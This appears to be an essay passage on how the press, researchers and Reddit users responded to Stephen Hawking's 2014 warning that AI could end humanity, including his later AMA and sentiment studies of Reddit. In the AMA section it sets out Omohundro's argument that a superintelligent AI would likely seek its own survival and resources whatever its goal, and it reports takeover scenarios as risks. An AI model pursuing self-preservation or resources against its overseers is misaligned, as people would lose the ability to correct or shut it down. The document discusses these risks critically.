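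Hawking replied that primitive forms of AI had proved very useful, but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he thought it would "take off on its own" and redesign itself faster and faster. Because people evolve slowly, he said, they "couldn't compete, and would be superseded".

The argument compares evolution, which needs many generations to change a brain, with a program that can rewrite itself, which needs only the time it takes to produce its next version. This difference in speed shows that people would fall behind, but not why the machine would harm them. Bostrom's answer was that its goal might conflict with ours. Hawking didn't mention goals in the remarks the BBC reported, so his audience had to supply the machine's motive, and the press offered one from films. The BBC's *Does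 AI really threaten the future of the human race?* carried a picture of Arnold Schwarzenegger in *Terminator 2*.

The first BBC report also quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who was less gloomy than Hawking. He believed that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time" and was betting that it would be a positive force. But he expected full AI within the next few decades and, like Hawking, thought disaster was possible. He said nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than us would help us, ignore us or "conceivably" destroy us.

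### The article of May 2014

Hawking had made a more careful case seven months earlier. In *Stephen Hawking*, published in The Independent on 1 May, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) warned readers not to dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction just because the film *Transcendence* was in cinemas. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist who co-wrote a well-known AI textbook. The other two co-authors, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, are physicists.

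They started with the benefits, which they thought could include an end to war, disease and poverty. They then turned to the risks, beginning with the nearest. Armies were already considering weapons that choose their own targets, and later AI might bring the economy "both great wealth and great dislocation". After that, they discussed machines more intelligent than people. They argued that no physical law prevents anyone from arranging particles to compute better than a human brain. Such machines could repeatedly improve their own design, as the mathematician Irving Good had suggested in 1965.

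The point about particles is hard to dispute, but it shows only that such a machine is possible, and the article gave no date for one. The four scientists wrote that if aliens told us they would arrive in a few decades, we wouldn't just tell them to call when they got here, but that the world was treating AI more or less that way. They saw little serious research on the risks outside four nonprofit institutes, including the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded.

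In December the headlines were about Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race, and no longer about the call for research. The BBC interview contained little new, since Hawking had also told the comedian John Oliver in June that AI "could design improvements to itself and outsmart us all".

### Replies in December

The news agency AFP found researchers divided over the warning. In *Artificial intelligence* (2014), Ingham and Mollard quoted Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert in Paris, who called the warning "over the top" and said Hawking had no data to support the idea of technology developing separately from humans. He was right that Hawking had no data, but nobody could have had data on a machine that didn't exist. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, was also guessing when he said that full AI would not come in his lifetime. He based the guess on robots' trouble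 in messy surroundings, where they lacked common sense.

Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, raised an objection that Hawking's argument had not addressed. Evolution has given people a motivation to survive, he said, and it would be very difficult to build that into a machine. Bostrom told the same reporters that the threat was not immediate, but that machine intelligence would eventually surpass ours and bring "significant existential risks".

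Two longer replies took the warning seriously without adopting its tone. In one, *Is Stephen Hawking right?* (2014), the computer scientist David Dowe shared Hawking's concern and pointed out that it was much older than the BBC interview. In 1967 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff wrote that there was "no prospect of very intelligent machines in the near future", but that the dangers were serious enough for many people to start thinking about them. He also expected the change to be sudden, with only a month or so between having no experience of serious machine intelligence and having a very intelligent machine.

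Dowe added a danger that doesn't require superintelligence. People were giving computers more and more responsibility, for instance in air traffic control and guided missiles, and errors in large systems are hard to find. He imagined speech recognition software getting some words wrong, a bad automatic translation making the error worse, and a machine receiving subtly corrupted instructions as a result. In his article for The Conversation, he asked scriptwriters and AI researchers to work out such scenarios together.

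The neurologist Steven Novella, a well-known scientific skeptic, was more irritated by the coverage. In *The Future Threat of AI*, posted on 12 December 2014, he wrote that Hawking's and Musk's names attracted attention and that the issue would distract the media "for a day or two". He thought it was too early to predict what self-aware machines would do, but he considered it reasonable to worry about them and called building in safeguards a "no-brainer". He asked for more on policy than Hawking had, writing that humans should keep the ability to shut the machines off and that countries should agree on enforceable limits before an arms race tempted them to drop the safeguards. He also described a less dramatic danger, in which machines look after people so well that they take away people's freedom.

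The two BBC reports, Ingham and Mollard, Dowe, and Novella don't mention Reddit, so they give no independent account of what its users wrote about the warning that December. *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020) used tweets from 2007 to 2018 and found that people mostly associated the risk of AI with existential risk, and that this association became popular after the last quarter of 2014. The timing fits Musk's and Hawking's warnings and suggests that Novella's "day or two" was much too short, but the Twitter data can't show whether the same thing happened on Reddit.

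### Bill Gates's answer in January 2015

On 28 January 2015 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, held an AMA. The Fiscal Times (2015) reported that recurring subjects included superintelligence, Bitcoin, jokes about Microsoft's less successful products, and a machine that turns sewage into drinking water.

A user called beastcoin asked Gates how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet activity could protect people by keeping information from the machines. Gates did not address encryption. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence* printed his answer, which began, "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." He said machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. "A few decades after that", they would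 be intelligent enough to be a concern. Gates said he agreed with Musk and "some others", and did not understand why some people weren't concerned.

Gates, whom the headline grouped with Musk and Hawking, agreed with Musk about the danger but not the timing. Musk's deleted comment had put the danger ten years away at most, while Gates expected decades of useful machines first. In the same AMA, Gates spoke enthusiastically about a Microsoft assistant that would remember everything for its users.

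### "The Terminator Conversation"

Hawking's own AMA opened on r/science on 27 July 2015. Its starting point was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which he and Musk had signed earlier that year, calling for research to keep AI beneficial. Because Hawking could not type answers quickly, the moderators collected questions and let users vote on them. He then chose which to answer, and the moderators posted his replies in October. The Associated Press story *Stephen Hawking fields questions on artificial intelligence* (2015) reported thousands of comments within a few hours.

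Some of the first questions were practical. Users asked whether AI needed an international body like the one for atomic energy, and whether programmers should give it code for self-preservation (Darrow, 2015, *Here's your chance to ask super-genius Stephen Hawking (almost) anything*). The published exchanges show what some users thought Hawking had meant, but not how many agreed with him, because the session was about AI from the start and he picked the questions.

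The best example came from a teacher of AI whose classes kept having what the teacher called "The Terminator Conversation". The teacher told students that the media exaggerated the dangers of AI. The real danger was that AI, like any complex code that nobody fully understands, would do something unpredictable in an unusual case. The teacher said such software has no motives or evil intentions and is "merely (ruthlessly)" optimizing a function that people wrote. Students who had read about Hawking and Musk then objected, because the press presented the two men as believers in "evil AI". The teacher knew that the open letter made no such claim, and asked Hawking whether his views and the teacher's could be reconciled.

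Hawking said the teacher was right about the media. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote, in the exchange Tegmark reproduced. A superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals weren't aligned with theirs. He compared such an AI to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who doesn't hate ants but floods an anthill because it is in the way.

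The two were closer than the teacher seems to have expected. Bostrom's paper-clip machine can also be described as a program that ruthlessly optimizes a function somebody wrote. Hawking added the issue of capability, since a bug that can be a nuisance in a weak program could be fatal in a superintelligence. His example leaves out that people would build the AI and could try to choose its goals, whereas ants don't build the engineers who flood them. Hawking's request that the teacher's students think about how to ensure AI's "beneficial use" depends on that difference.

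He was also a little hard on the media. His remarks to the BBC had described a frightening outcome without explaining the machine's goals, and anyone who heard only those remarks could hardly be blamed for thinking of *The Terminator*. His clearer explanation didn't produce calmer headlines either. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* quoted the line about malice and competence accurately, but its headline said AI could wipe out humanity.

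### Evolution, timing and jobs

A biologist put a stronger form of Tucker's objection to Hawking. The biologist wrote that living things compete for resources because billions of years of selection have favored those that reproduce, and asked why an AI that had never gone through this would be interested in taking over. Hawking agreed that people shouldn't assume an AI would have the goals of an evolved creature. But he cited the researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that an extremely intelligent AI would probably seek survival and resources whatever its goal, which is much the same point as Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. On this view, an AI would probably try to preserve itself even if programmers never wrote the self-preservation code that users had asked about.

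Hawking's BBC argument lacked this step. It answers the claim that only evolution can produce a survival drive, though it holds only if the AI pursues a goal persistently enough for survival to matter.

A recent graduate in AI and cognitive science told Hawking that an existential threat "still seems very foreign to me", and asked if he was worried about current systems or wanted people to prepare early for something distant. Hawking said the latter. He wrote that AI researchers had no consensus on when human-level AI would arrive, and that nobody should trust anyone who claimed to be sure whether it would come in their lifetime. His advice is a reason to doubt Cohn's confidence as well as Musk's.

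Another user asked whether machines would cause mass unemployment or people would always find more work. The user noted that some people compared this fear to that of the Luddites, who had revolted against machines 200 years earlier. Hawking answered that the outcome would depend on how people shared what the machines produced. Everyone could live in "luxurious leisure", or most people could end up "miserably poor" if the machines' owners lobbied successfully against redistribution. He thought the trend so far was toward the second outcome.

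The World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* put this answer in its headline, which didn't mention extinction. When Hawking died in March 2018, Reddit users shared the answer again in several subreddits, and it received nearly 7,000 upvotes in the one devoted to socialism, according to *Stephen Hawking's Warning on Robot Automation is More Relevant than Ever*. Socialists had their own reasons to like the answer, so the votes are weak evidence of what Reddit users as a whole thought.

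### Later studies of Reddit

Researchers have since measured how Reddit users write about AI, but none of the studies described here covers 2014. *Tweeting AI* (Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati, 2017) mainly studies Twitter and covers Reddit in an appendix. The researchers collected 21,420 posts by 5,382 users from r/artificial, r/machinelearning and r/datascience, dated November 2016 to March 2017, and used software that counts emotion-related words. By this measure, the Reddit posts were more positive than the tweets.

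The choice of subreddits probably explains much of that. More than half of the posts were questions, and the largest topic was careers in data science. A program that counts words will rate a polite question about degrees as positive, whatever the person asking thinks about superintelligence. The researchers also reported that no post had a single downvote, and suggested that this was due to the nature of the subreddits. More likely, the data they downloaded didn't include downvotes, since some of the posts came from Reddit's "controversial" listing, which is for posts that divide voters.

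*Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023) did include the two subreddits that had mattered most in 2014. The researchers gathered 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits, from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to 8 June 2023. A program grouped the comments by topic, and an early version of ChatGPT labeled each one positive, neutral or negative. Two of the researchers labeled 200 comments themselves to check the model, which scored 0.7 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. That is good enough for broad comparisons, but many individual comments are mislabeled.

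Users in r/technology wrote mainly about technical advances, while those in r/Futurology were more interested in what AI would do to society. The researchers classed r/Futurology as a "non-tech" subreddit, along with the stock-trading forum r/wallstreetbets. Both r/technology and r/Futurology had more negative comments than positive ones, but positive comments were more common in r/singularity, whose members discuss the arrival of superhuman AI.

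However, a negative comment could be dismissive of AI rather than fearful of it. The example that Qi and colleagues printed came from a user who thought GPT-4 understood nothing and that AI was "just another marketing buzzword". A comment predicting that AI would kill everyone could get the same label. The largest topic was whether AI could be conscious or intelligent. None of the ten largest topics was about human extinction, although those ten made up only 29% of the discussion.

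Newer studies have the same difficulty. *Analyzing User Perceptions of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Reddit* (2025) examined 10,733 comments about ChatGPT and its Chinese rival DeepSeek, and treated the frequency of words such as "like" as a sign of interest and optimism, although "like" very often just marks a comparison. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) classed 38% of its Reddit posts about chatbots as negative, 20% as positive and 42% as neutral, and tracked how these percentages changed when companies released new models. Those users were judging products they could try for themselves, while users in December 2014 would have had Siri and Cleverbot.
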